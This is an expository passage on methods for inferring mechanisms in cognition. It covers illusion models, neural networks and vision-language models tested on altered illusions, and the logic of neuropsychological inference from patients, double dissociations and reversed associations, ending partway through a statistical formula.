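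Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025), in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, pointed out that researchers had evaluated both Peters's and Bays's models on pairs of objects of equal weight, which people rarely meet outside a laboratory. To test the models on a wider range of objects, they had 30 participants lift pairs drawn from 15 cubes that varied in size, weight and density. According to the model of Peters and colleagues, two cubes of almost equal density should seem even closer in density than they are, which would reverse the illusion. But the smaller cube still felt heavier. Pisu and colleagues concluded that no existing model fits all the results. Their own equation fits very well, but it describes how people judge weight without explaining why they judge it that way.

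Some evidence supports the more general idea that people rely less on a signal when it becomes less reliable. In *How wearing a glove affects perceived weight*, Smeets and Brenner expected a thick glove to make judgements of weight more variable and so increase the illusion. On average it did neither. But among 30 people who lifted the objects, those whose judgements became more variable with the glove tended to show a larger illusion with it (a correlation of 0.48). Among 21 others who pushed the objects instead, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

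### The eye and the hand

All these accounts treat perception as a single estimate, but people use vision both to judge objects and to handle them. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale tested both uses with the Ebbinghaus illusion. They replaced the central discs in the picture with thin plastic ones that people could pick up, and recorded how far the finger and thumb opened as the hand approached a disc. People misjudged the discs' relative sizes, but how far they opened their hands depended mostly on the true size.

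Goodale and David Milner had already proposed that the brain has one visual pathway for perception and another for action, partly because some patients could grasp objects they could not describe, while others could describe objects they could not grasp. The Ebbinghaus result seemed to show the same division in healthy people. This interpretation depends on comparing two tasks, so the tasks need to differ only in whether they involve perception or action.

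The tasks also differed in that people compared two discs when they judged size but reached for only one. In 2000 Volker Franz and colleagues found that comparing two discs directly produces a larger illusion than adding up the effects on each disc separately. When they matched the tasks better, the illusion affected grasping about as much as perception. Supporters of the two-pathway account replied that people might be moving their fingers to avoid the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles, which would change the grip without any illusion of size.

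In a study published in 2016, Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this reply with 144 participants in four laboratories. The illusion affected grasping, and obstacle avoidance could not explain the effect. The Ebbinghaus illusion is therefore no longer good evidence that vision guides the hand separately from perception. The result does not refute the theory of two pathways, because the evidence from patients does not depend on the illusion.

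### Networks that see illusions

Researchers can also ask whether an artificial network makes the same visual errors as people. A striking case involves the rotating snakes, a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn, especially when the viewer's eyes move. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) used PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. The training videos showed natural scenes from the viewpoint of a moving person.

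Watanabe and colleagues then gave the network the still picture, and it predicted frames in which the rings had turned in the direction people see. It predicted no rotation for similar pictures that look still to people. The researchers took this as support for the idea that predictive coding contributes to the illusion. The same group later tested 1,500 images and reported in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) that the network clearly separated a group of illusory images from the others.

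In an independent 2023 study, Lakshmi Kirubeswaran and Katherine Storrs reproduced the original result. They then trained ten networks with the same design on the same videos, and only some showed the illusion. If predictive coding were enough to cause the illusion, all ten should have shown it, so the original result depended partly on how the first network's training happened to turn out. None of the ten predicted motion in a greyscale version of the snakes, although people see it move.

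Other mechanisms can produce the illusion. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, derived it from a grid of standard motion detectors whose responses level off when the signal is strong. Their model makes no predictions about future frames and has no adjustable parameters. It also accounts for a weak illusion in the opposite direction at certain shades of grey. They presented it as the fifth model of the illusion.

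Networks that process still images can show illusions of brightness and colour. In 2019 Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues reported that networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs, or to correct for the colour of the lighting, shifted the brightness or colour of identical patches in the same direction as human perception does. A grey patch might come out darker on a light background than on a dark one. Nobody had trained the networks to make these errors, so some human illusions may be by-products of adapting to natural images. But in 2020 the group found that some of the networks' illusions did not match human ones. More complex networks could also be worse at reproducing the human errors, so a network that is better at its task is not necessarily a better model of human vision.

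### Do vision-language models see or remember?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are harder to interpret because their training data probably include descriptions of the classic illusions. When shown the Ebbinghaus illusion, a model may correctly answer that the two central discs are the same size, although most people see a difference. It may have compared the discs, or it may have recognised the picture and repeated the textbook answer.

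Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated these possibilities by changing the pictures. They altered 27 classic illusions to reverse the correct answer, so that the discs, for example, really differed in size. They left the surrounding circles, or whatever else causes the illusion, in place. They also made control versions of both the original and altered pictures, with the cause of the illusion removed. For every picture they asked two opposite questions, such as whether the discs were the same and whether they were different, and counted the model as correct only if it got both right. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the 15 models they tested, all released in 2025.

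| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-5's score collapsed when the illusions were altered so that the correct answer changed, even though people could easily see the change. A model that cannot detect small differences would also answer that everything is equal, so the controls test for this by removing the familiar surroundings. GPT-5 had some trouble detecting differences, getting only about half of the altered controls right, but it did far worse when the surroundings were present. Sun and colleagues divide the drop on the illusions by the drop on the controls, which gives 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97, for GPT-5. They conclude that memory overrides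 the model's visual input.

For Claude Opus 4.1 the ratio is 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and vision. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals. Its average across the two was 48.09 per cent, the same as GPT-5's, so the average alone hides the difference between the two models. The small Qwen model gave the same answer to two opposite questions in nearly half of all cases, so its scores are weak evidence about its vision.

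Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the pictures carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's score on the altered pictures by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. They took the gain as a sign that the model could see the difference once it stopped relying on memory. But a model that switched from answering "the same" to answering "different" would show the same changes in score without seeing any better. Better vision should raise the score on altered pictures without greatly lowering it on the originals.

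*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes a competition entry that tries to reduce a model's errors by weakening or removing the misleading surroundings before the model receives the picture, then telling it to compare what is left. This may improve the answers, but it doesn't show whether the model could have made the comparison with the surroundings in place.

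### From a shared error to a shared mechanism

When a network and a person make the same mistake, they may work in the same way. The evidence for this is stronger if the mistake would be unlikely had they worked differently. A match on one picture is weak evidence, as the five models of the snakes illustrate. A better test is to vary the picture and check whether the network's error grows, shrinks and reverses where the human error does. This test also needs control pictures without the cause of the illusion, several networks trained from different random starting points, and, for models trained on text about illusions, pictures that are unlikely to be in their training data. Researchers should also change the supposed cause inside the network or its training to see whether the error changes with it.

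In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) studied the illusion that low contrast makes motion look slower. They trained a small network to identify the speed and direction of moving patches cut from 200 photographs. The eight training speeds appeared equally often, so the data gave the network no reason to learn that slow motion was more common. Its speed estimates were still lower for low-contrast patterns, and it made the same errors as people about the direction of a thin, faint rhombus.

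The illusion came from a property of the photographs. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to be similar in brightness, so a slow-moving patch changes less from frame to frame than a fast-moving one. The network had learned to associate low contrast with low speed. When Rideaux and Welchman altered the training images to reverse this association, a network trained on them estimated low-contrast patterns to be faster. Training a network mostly on fast motion did not remove the original illusion.

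This showed that the illusion can arise without a slow-speed prior, but it left open whether people have one. Rideaux and Welchman then tested people with patterns whose speed fluctuated. The fluctuation made speed harder to judge without lowering the contrast, so a slow-speed prior should have made these patterns look slower too. They concluded that the human illusion depends on contrast, not on uncertainty in general. Their explanation still fits Helmholtz's broader idea because it relies on a regularity learned from past experience, but it is a different regularity from the one Weiss and colleagues had assumed, that things tend to move slowly.

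## What must be true for a damaged brain to reveal the normal one?

In papers published in 1984 and 1986, the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind inferences from patients like HM and KF. Max Coltheart restated them in *Assumptions and methods in cognitive neuropsychology* (2001). Cognitive neuropsychologists rarely test these assumptions directly, and mostly expect the field's results to justify or discredit them. Any of them could be false, and each, if false, would lead to a different kind of wrong conclusion.

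### The assumptions and how they could fail

Modularity has two parts, one of which is that the mind has separable components. If a man still recognises faces after a stroke but no longer recognises household objects, researchers might conclude that faces and objects have separate recognition modules. They would be wrong if a single system stored both in the same connections and the stroke happened to weaken those that mattered more for objects.

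The other part, which Caramazza called fractionation, is that an injury can impair one module and spare the rest. If the cells of two modules were thoroughly mixed in the same patch of cortex, any patient who lost one module would lose the other too, and researchers would probably mistake them for a single module.

Universality is the assumption that all normal people share the same functional architecture. As Davies explains, it allows for people whose components work better or worse than average, but it treats the complete absence of a component as abnormal. Suppose a man taught himself as a child to add, and can do it only by picturing beads on a wire. If a stroke destroys his visual imagery, he can no longer add. Researchers who assumed that he had been like everyone else would wrongly conclude that normal addition depends on visual imagery.

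Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017) point out in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* that standard brain imaging also relies on these assumptions, because it averages activity across many people to find out what each region does. Only the remaining assumption, about the effects of damage, is specific to studying patients.

Coltheart's version is subtractivity, the assumption that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". Damage can impair or delete components and the connections between them. If the brain of a patient with KF's scores had instead built a new route into long-term memory in the years since his injury, one that no uninjured person has, he would learn word lists normally with hardly any short-term store, and researchers would wrongly infer that everyone's memory has such a route.

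Caramazza's version, transparency, assumes that a patient's cognitive system is "fundamentally the same as that of a normal subject" apart from a local change, so the patient's behaviour reveals the normal system once researchers have the right hypothesis about the damage. Fischer-Baum and Campana treat transparency and subtractivity as the same assumption. A newly created component would violate both, but transparency can also fail when damage adds nothing. For example, a woman's injured letter-recognition module might send out random signals instead of none. If the signals disrupted the intact module that stores word meanings, she would have trouble understanding speech as well as print, and researchers might infer that recognising letters and understanding speech share a module. Subtractivity would hold because she has gained no component, but her behaviour would be misleading unless someone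 thought of the random signals.

Patients often find another way to do a task. Davies notes that such a strategy does not by itself call subtractivity into question, even if it brings performance back to normal. For example, someone who can no longer recognise written words at a glance may name the letters one by one and work out the word from its spelling. Any literate adult can do this, so the patient is using intact components in an unusual combination. Subtractivity would fail if the patient's brain had developed a way of processing print that uninjured readers do not have.

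Compensation can still hide a deficit. If the tester counts only errors, the letter-by-letter reader may appear to have normal word recognition. Timing each word would reveal the deficit, because reading time would rise steeply with the number of letters.

### When damage changes the undamaged parts

The woman with the random signals is imaginary, but the psychologist Martha Farah argued that something similar happens in real patients. *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (Farah, 1994) criticised what she called the locality assumption, that undamaged components continue to work as they did before the damage. She thought this was probably false in general, because the brain's components constantly influence one another. One of her three examples was the loss of knowledge about living things.

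In 1984 Warrington and Shallice described JBR, who had recovered from a brain infection. He could identify 90 per cent of pictured nonliving things but only 6 per cent of living ones. He defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but when asked about a parrot he said "don't know". Other patients had the opposite problem, though less severely. One of them, VER, matched spoken words to pictures correctly 86 per cent of the time for animals and 63 per cent for objects. Under the locality assumption, the natural conclusion is that the mind stores knowledge of living and nonliving things separately.

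Warrington and her colleagues suggested another possibility, that JBR might have lost visual knowledge and VER functional knowledge, because people tell living things apart mainly by how they look and artefacts more by what they are for. But a patient who had lost only visual knowledge should still know that parrots talk, and patients like JBR usually do badly on such facts too. One of them identified only 58 per cent of animals from easy descriptions that did not mention appearance, such as the farm animal that supplies milk.

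Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a connectionist network to show how this could happen without separate stores for living and nonliving things. They first asked students to underline the visual or the functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. The ratio of visual to functional descriptions was 7.7 to 1 for living things and 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. They gave the network 60 units for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge, and trained it to link the names and pictures of ten living and ten nonliving things. On average, 16.1 of the visual units and 2.1 of the functional ones took part in representing a living thing, compared with 9.4 and 6.7 for a nonliving thing.

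The table shows the results of destroying only visual units. The last two columns compare the activity of the undamaged functional units with the correct pattern, on a scale where the intact network scores 1.

| Visual units destroyed | Living things correct | Nonliving things correct | Functional units, living | Functional units, nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
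| 40% | 86% | 91% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The network lost nearly all its ability to name and match living things, as JBR had. Destroying 99 per cent of the functional units instead reduced its score on nonliving things to 73 per cent and left living things at 100. The last two columns are the evidence against locality. Damage to the visual units left the functional units intact, but each functional unit relies on signals from the other units that represent the same thing. Most of the units for a parrot are visual, so without them the few functional ones get too little input to reach their normal activity.

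Although the damage in this model is purely subtractive and the network does have separate visual and functional components, someone who assumed locality would have drawn the boundary in the wrong place, between living and nonliving things. The model does not establish that human knowledge is organised this way, and Farah and McClelland acknowledge that reading the activity of units is a very different test from asking a patient questions. But the same pattern appeared in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units, so the result does not depend on one choice of settings.

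Farah proposed replacing locality with the assumption that processing is graded, distributed and interactive, rather than giving up on inference from patients. One reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), agreed that locality should be dropped but objected to the word "distributed", because a network can have one unit for each person or object and still violate locality if its units affect one another. It also maintained that many cognitive neuropsychologists already worked without the assumption. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked exactly how Farah's models violated locality, and complained that she had not treated the issue rigorously enough for anyone to evaluate her claims.

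Neither reply removes the practical difficulty. Without locality, researchers can't infer a diagram of components directly from a list of spared and impaired tasks. They have to specify how the components interact and work out what each kind of damage would do, which usually requires a computer model.

### Is behaviour enough?

Two years before Farah's paper, Caramazza had debated a broader version of this problem with Stephen Kosslyn and James Intriligator of Harvard. In *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Possible?*, Caramazza (1992) argued that researchers could develop theories of the mind from patients' behaviour, independently of neuroanatomy. In *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992) agreed that patients' behaviour constrains such theories, since any theory must account for it. But they doubted that anyone could infer the components of the mind from patterns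 of deficits alone. They compared the attempt to sitting on a one-legged stool when brain research and computational models could provide two more legs.

Their own patient, RV, had a lesion in the left frontal lobe. A scan also showed unusually low metabolism much further back, in a region that helps to identify shapes. They showed him shapes made by filling in cells of a grid. Unlike healthy people, he took longer as the shapes became more complex. This effect disappeared when they removed the grid lines, but he was no faster overall without them, and scattering random marks over the shapes did not bring the effect back. These last two results count against the explanation that RV had a damaged module for detecting lines, which the grid overloaded.

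Kosslyn and Intriligator suggested that RV's shape system had slowed down so much that another, intact system finished first. That system records locations, so it treated each shape as a list of filled cells and took longer when the list was longer. In healthy people it is too slow to influence the task. If this is right, RV's odd performance came from an intact component, and he is another case in which subtractivity holds but a simple reading of the behaviour is wrong.

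Kosslyn and Intriligator also disputed Caramazza's interpretation of NG, a woman who misread the ends of words. She made errors on the right side of ordinary words, the left side of mirror-reversed words and the bottom of vertical ones. She also got the last letters wrong when someone spelled a word aloud to her and when she spelled one herself. Caramazza inferred that reading and spelling use a representation of letter order that does not depend on where the letters appear. They replied that NG might underestimate how far she had to scan along a word, and that she might visualise words in order to spell them or to understand someone else's spelling.

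Caramazza's hypothesis explains all these errors, while theirs needs the added assumption that NG visualised words whenever she spelled. But they noted that she also neglected the right half of some objects, which a deficit confined to letters would not explain. Their best suggestion for settling the matter was to check whether spreading the letters out slowed her reading, as the scanning explanation predicts, and this test needs only behavioural evidence.

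Caramazza's general defence of the method was pragmatic. He argued that all scientific observations depend on theory, and that the method is justified if it produces real insight into normal cognition. Kosslyn and Intriligator answered that rival explanations are easy to invent in cognitive neuropsychology but hard to find in physics, which has a settled framework. They also asked how anyone could tell that the method was working without an independent check. This is a fair objection to relying on patients alone, but it is much weaker when experiments on healthy people support the same conclusion.

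### Reorganisation after a stroke

Critics of locality and of subtractivity have both pointed to the brain's ability to change after an injury. In most readers, the visual word form area, a region low in the back of the left hemisphere, responds more to words than to other things they see. When a stroke damages this region, brain scans typically show more activity than usual in the matching region of the right hemisphere, in tissue next to the injury, or both.

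This extra activity has at least three possible explanations. Reading may have moved to the right hemisphere. Or the right hemisphere may always have had a modest ability to read, which the patient now relies on and improves with practice. Or the activity may get in the way. In 2005 Margaret Naeser and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt active areas in the right hemispheres of people with aphasia, and their speech improved. Yet other patients who had partly recovered from a stroke on one side lost much of what they had regained when a second stroke damaged the other, as a physician reported as early as 1877. In those patients the second hemisphere must have been helping.

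A change in the location of activity is therefore not necessarily a change in functional architecture. Fischer-Baum and Campana describe four things that might happen to a function when a stroke destroys its usual region:

- The function is lost, and the patient relies more on other routes that were there before.
- Another region takes over the function at no cost to its existing work.
- Another region takes over the function, but its existing work suffers.
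- The surviving regions develop a new kind of processing.

They argue that only the last of these clearly violates subtractivity. If another region takes over a function, researchers can be misled about where that function normally resides, but they need not be misled about which functions exist if the processing is the same as before. A patient who reads with the right hemisphere and cannot recognise faces is still evidence that face recognition can be lost while reading is preserved.

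The third possibility is more troublesome than they allow. In 2014 Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut described patients with damage low in the back of the left hemisphere who had severe reading problems and slight trouble with faces. Patients with damage on the right showed the reverse. Behrmann and Plaut inferred that both hemispheres process both words and faces, which counts against separate modules. Fischer-Baum and Campana suggest instead that reading and face recognition start out as separate modules on opposite sides, and that after a left-sided stroke, reading moves into the face region and interferes with face recognition. If so, the takeover created an association between two deficits that misled researchers about what the components are as well as where they are. Gerstmann syndrome had already shown that associations are unreliable evidence, and takeover is another way they can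 arise.

Fischer-Baum and Campana found no evidence that a stroke leaves people with fundamentally new cognitive functions. They thought it very unlikely that researchers would find any, since other methods have so often supported conclusions drawn from patients. This agreement is good evidence that reorganisation has not undermined the field's conclusions as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about any one patient tested years after an injury. Scans that show only how active a region is cannot settle the matter either. Fischer-Baum and Campana suggested that methods for decoding patterns of activity might help. A researcher could use them to test whether the right-hemisphere region represents words as the left one normally does.

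### Single patients or group averages

Medical researchers usually study groups of patients, partly because individuals vary. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying patients one at a time. Universality lets researchers average the results of healthy people, because it assumes that they all have the same architecture. But researchers cannot assume in advance that injuries have altered that architecture in the same way, even in patients with the same diagnosis. Caramazza wrote, in the passage that Davies quotes, that grouping patients without this assumption "results in meaningless entities".

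Suppose that five of ten patients with the same diagnosis read 90 per cent of real words and 10 per cent of made-up words, while the other five do the reverse. The group averages 50 per cent on both. A researcher who saw only the averages would report a moderate, general reading problem that none of the patients has, and would miss the double dissociation. Sorting the patients into two groups would fix this, but the researcher would first have to look at each patient's scores.

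Inference from a single case, however, depends heavily on universality. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, by the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg, criticises treating a dissociation as equally informative about everyone just because it has been shown to exist. When a striking dissociation is rare, cognitive neuropsychologists usually explain that few injuries damage only one module. But it could be rare because the patient's mind was already unusual before the injury, like that of the man who added with imaginary beads.

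When more patients show the same pattern, it is less likely that the first patient's mind was unusual before the injury, so the later patients who resembled KF strengthen the evidence from his case. Researchers can analyse each patient separately and still compare them, an approach that later became known as the case series. If a pattern remains very rare, though, further tests of the same patient cannot settle whether the injury or the person was unusual. Researchers would need evidence from before the injury, which they seldom have.

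### Disorders present from birth

If universality holds, HM and KF had ordinary adult minds before their brain damage, but a child with a developmental disorder never had one. In 2002 Michael Thomas and Annette Karmiloff-Smith challenged the assumption, which they called residual normality, that such a child's mind develops normally except for one missing part. Early damage alters what a brain learns, and what it learns shapes its other parts. A normal score is therefore weaker evidence of a normal component in such a child than in an adult with a recent injury, since the child may have learned to do the task differently from the start.

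Many cognitive neuropsychologists nonetheless use developmental disorders as evidence about normal architecture. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, argues against relying on behaviour alone to do this. She draws on research into face processing in autism and in Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, and concludes that a mind can appear modular even when its development and underlying organisation are not.

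In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan replied that Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith were right about children, but that the same caution applies to adults. They used a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs, including regular ones like "liked" and exceptions. The intact network got them all right. They then trained it in two abnormal conditions. With 80 per cent of its connections missing from the start, it got 75 per cent of regular verbs right but only 22 per cent of exceptions, which depend on particular combinations of sounds. In the other condition, the network often failed to register the regular ending during training, as a child with a hearing or language impairment might. It then got 97 per cent of exceptions right but only 38 per cent of regular verbs.

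A single network produced both patterns, even though two children with these scores would look like good evidence for separate regular and exception modules. McClelland and Lupyan accept that the contrast would be less extreme in real children, whose perceptual problems would affect some exceptions too. Their simulation covers only development, and for adults they rely on other models, including Farah and McClelland's, in which the damage comes after learning.

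Developmental cases can still count against some theories. If a theory holds that nobody can learn to read without a good short-term memory for speech, one child who has learned to read well without it is a counterexample, however unusual that child's mind may be. But the case would not show whether other children normally rely on that memory when learning to read.

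## What does a double dissociation establish?

Even if brain damage only removes or weakens components, and everyone starts with the same ones, opposite dissociations in two patients do not logically imply that the two tasks use different modules. Many researchers hoped they would, but the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out the logical gap in 1968. Davies notes that Weiskrantz later defended the inference as a pragmatic argument that was "no less valuable for that".

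### One component, two levels of damage

A patient may fail only one of two tasks because that task is harder, as with Lashley's mazes. Tim Shallice called such a dissociation a resource artefact, one that arises because the two tasks place different demands on the same component. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example that many people can walk but not run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs.

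A double dissociation seemed to rule out the possibility that one task is just harder than the other, because there are presumably no patients who can run but not walk. But in 1988 Shallice used an invented example to show that two tasks can dissociate in both directions even if they depend entirely on the same component, provided they deteriorate at different rates when it is damaged.

| Damage to the component | Task I | Task II |
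|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 70% |
| Severe | 10% | 20% |

Performance on Task I barely drops with mild damage and then falls sharply as the damage increases, while performance on Task II declines more steadily. The mildly damaged patient and the severely damaged patient differ only in how much of the one component they have lost. But the first does better on Task I than on Task II, and the second does the reverse, so each seems to have lost something that the other kept.

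We can detect this by comparing the patients on each task, instead of comparing the tasks within each patient. Here the mildly damaged patient does better on both tasks. This must happen if there is only one component and losing more of it never improves performance. Shallice therefore required a crossover, in which one patient does significantly better than the other on Task I and significantly worse on Task II. HM and KF meet this condition, since HM could repeat more digits than KF but learned fewer word pairs.

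Davies warns that two patients do not show a crossover just because each has one normal and one impaired score. Suppose scores of 80 and above are normal on both tasks. One patient scores 98 on Task I and 79 on Task II, and another scores 50 and 81. Each is normal on one task and impaired on the other, but the two-point gap between them on Task II could easily be chance. A single component could explain these scores if the second patient had lost more of it and the extra loss did not affect performance on Task II.

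### Tasks that share everything

A crossover is evidence against the idea that both tasks depend on a single component that damage can only weaken, but it doesn't show that each task has its own module. For example, a system might have two units, a and b, each with a strength of 1 when healthy. Task I succeeds if 0.8a + 0.4b is at least 0.6, and Task II succeeds if 0.4a + 0.8b is at least 0.6.

| State of the units | Task I total | Task II total | Result |
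|---|---|---|---|
| Both healthy | 1.2 | 1.2 | Both succeed |
| a removed | 0.4 | 0.8 | Only Task II succeeds |
| b removed | 0.8 | 0.4 | Only Task I succeeds |
| Both reduced to 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Both fail |

Both units contribute to both tasks, and in the healthy system each task gets a third of its total from the unit it can do without. A researcher who saw only the successes and failures would probably infer a separate module for each task.

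In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, the philosopher of science Glymour (1994) describes a similar system, in which two modules both help to identify rectangles and ovals, but one is worse at ovals and the other at rectangles. He explains that a double dissociation in such a case supports the conclusion that some module is involved in the first task and a different module in the second, but not that either module is unnecessary for the other task.

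The shared part of the system can also be much larger than the part that differs. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines someone who knows no anatomy and meets two people, one allergic to prawns and the other to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, so the observer might wrongly infer that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. In *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, Bergeron points out that the same caution applies to patients who can recognise faces but not objects, or objects but not faces. The two abilities evidently share the early stages of vision, so such patients are at most evidence that each ability also uses something the other does not.

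Chater's most troubling example for work with patients shows how back-up strategies can produce a double dissociation. Healthy people usually stand and use their right hand to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. After an injury to the right hand, someone can still pick fruit with the left but can hardly write. After an injury to the legs, someone can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The two activities dissociate in both directions even though they normally use the same parts of the body in the same way. As with letter-by-letter readers, a researcher needs to know what method a patient uses for the preserved task, as well as how accurate or fast the patient is.

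The systems in all these examples have distinct parts, but Shallice also described a case where the system may not. A patient with a small blind area might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, while another has the reverse problem. Together they show a double dissociation with a crossover, but it would make little sense to say that the visual system has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15. The cells that serve these positions belong to a continuous map, and a researcher who assigned a module to every dissociated position could keep adding modules indefinitely. The researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether the damage is to two places on a map or to two modules.

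Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take two components for one. Bergeron argues that components can be distinct even if damage to one always disrupts the other's work. Broca's area, for example, may put the sounds of speech in order, while another region supplies them. If that other region fails, Broca's area cannot contribute to speech, although it is intact and might still order hand movements. An association can therefore be misleading even when the two components lie far apart in the brain.

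### A circuit that produces the wrong diagram

Chater and Ganis tested the inference on a system whose structure they knew completely. The system was a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that computers use to store a single digit. It receives a stream of a's and b's and has two tasks. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps outputting one letter regardless of what arrives next. A control signal switches it between the tasks.

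They worked out the effect of cutting each wire in turn or damaging each of the circuit's logic gates in various ways. Five lesions stopped only repetition, nine stopped only rehearsal, and 16 stopped both. The obvious diagram has a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a decision box that chooses between them. Damage to the decision box would explain why so many lesions stopped both tasks.

One half of the circuit controls whether letters enter, the other half holds the current letter, and both tasks use both halves. The double dissociation therefore suggests a wrong diagram, in which each task has its own part. It also seems to count against the correct diagram, because damage to either half should impair both tasks.

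This happens because a gate can fail in different ways. An AND gate should give a signal only when both its inputs are on. A damaged one might always give a signal, never give one, or copy one of its inputs. Equally severe faults in the same gate can therefore have very different effects on the two tasks. Shallice's argument treats damage as the loss of some quantity, but this circuit has no such quantity.

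The form of the errors that some of the lesions caused gave a reason to doubt the box diagrams. One lesion made the circuit output b for every a and a for every b during repetition, and alternate endlessly between the letters during rehearsal. None of the box diagrams that Chater and Ganis considered could explain this. A researcher who recorded only which tasks failed would have missed it.

The circuit proves that the inference can fail, but it is poor evidence about how often it fails in people. It has only seven gates, so a single fault can transform what it does. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, quote Shallice's objection to earlier demonstrations with small artificial networks, that no single neuron in a brain is likely to matter much, and respond with a network in which every unit has only a small influence. They also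 suggest testing whether people can do both tasks at once, since a single system that has to switch between the tasks could not. Success on this test would be more informative than failure, because people may be unable to combine two tasks for trivial reasons, such as needing the same hand for both.

### Reversed association

The crossover condition assumes that losing more of a component never improves performance. If a process can be too strong as well as too weak, it can produce a crossover on its own. Suppose that Task I measures how few mistakes someone makes and Task II measures how much they finish in a minute, and that both depend on how cautious the person is. Brain damage makes one patient rash and another overcautious. The scores might look like this:

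| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Rash patient | 40 | 95 |
| Healthy person | 95 | 95 |
| Overcautious patient | 95 | 40 |

Each patient is normal on one task and badly impaired on the other, although only one thing about them has changed.

To exclude such cases, Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking for a reversed association, which they define as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. If a single process drives both tasks, and each score changes in only one direction as that process strengthens, then the relation between the scores must be monotonic, meaning that a graph of one against the other either never falls or never rises. A reversed association breaks this rule because the two scores differ in the same direction between some people or conditions and in opposite directions between others.

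The three people in the table do not show one. But suppose that another patient scores 60 on both tasks. This patient is worse than the healthy person at both, while the rash and overcautious patients differ in opposite directions on the two tasks. No level of caution could produce these scores, so at least one other process must be involved. A score of 60 on Task I would put the patient between rash and normal, and everyone in that range should score 95 on Task II.

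Here, the scores of the patient who does badly on everything rule out a single process, although researchers usually regard such patients as uninformative. The extra process may be of little interest, though, because someone with poor eyesight or severe fatigue might also score 60 on both tasks. A reversed association can therefore be good evidence of more than one process without being evidence that each task has its own.

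In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij gave a counterexample to Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association occurs only if the processes can vary independently. In their example, one process has strength p and the other has strength −p², so the first completely determines the second. Task I depends on their sum, p − p², and Task II depends on p alone. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, both scores rise, with Task I going from 0.16 to 0.25. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, Task II keeps improving but Task I falls back to 0.16. The association reverses even though the two processes cannot vary independently.

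They also showed when the extra test is unnecessary. If more of any process always improves the score on both tasks, an ordinary crossover is enough to exclude a single process. This assumption seems reasonable for digit span and word-pair learning, because it is hard to see how too much of the same memory process could lower either score. It is less safe where brain damage might change a patient's speed, caution or willingness to guess.

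### Is the difference real?

All these arguments assume that one score is really higher than another. Researchers often count a score as impaired if it falls more than two standard deviations below the average of a healthy control group. By this rule, a patient who is 1.9 standard deviations below average on one task and 2.1 below on another counts as normal on the first and impaired on the second. As Davies recounts, John Crawford and two colleagues proposed in 2003 that a dissociation should also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores.

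A standard test would compare two groups, but here one of the groups is a single person. In 1998 Crawford, David Howell and Paul Garthwaite published a method that compares the gap between the patient's scores with the gaps found among the controls:

t = (z₁ − z₂) / √[(2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n]

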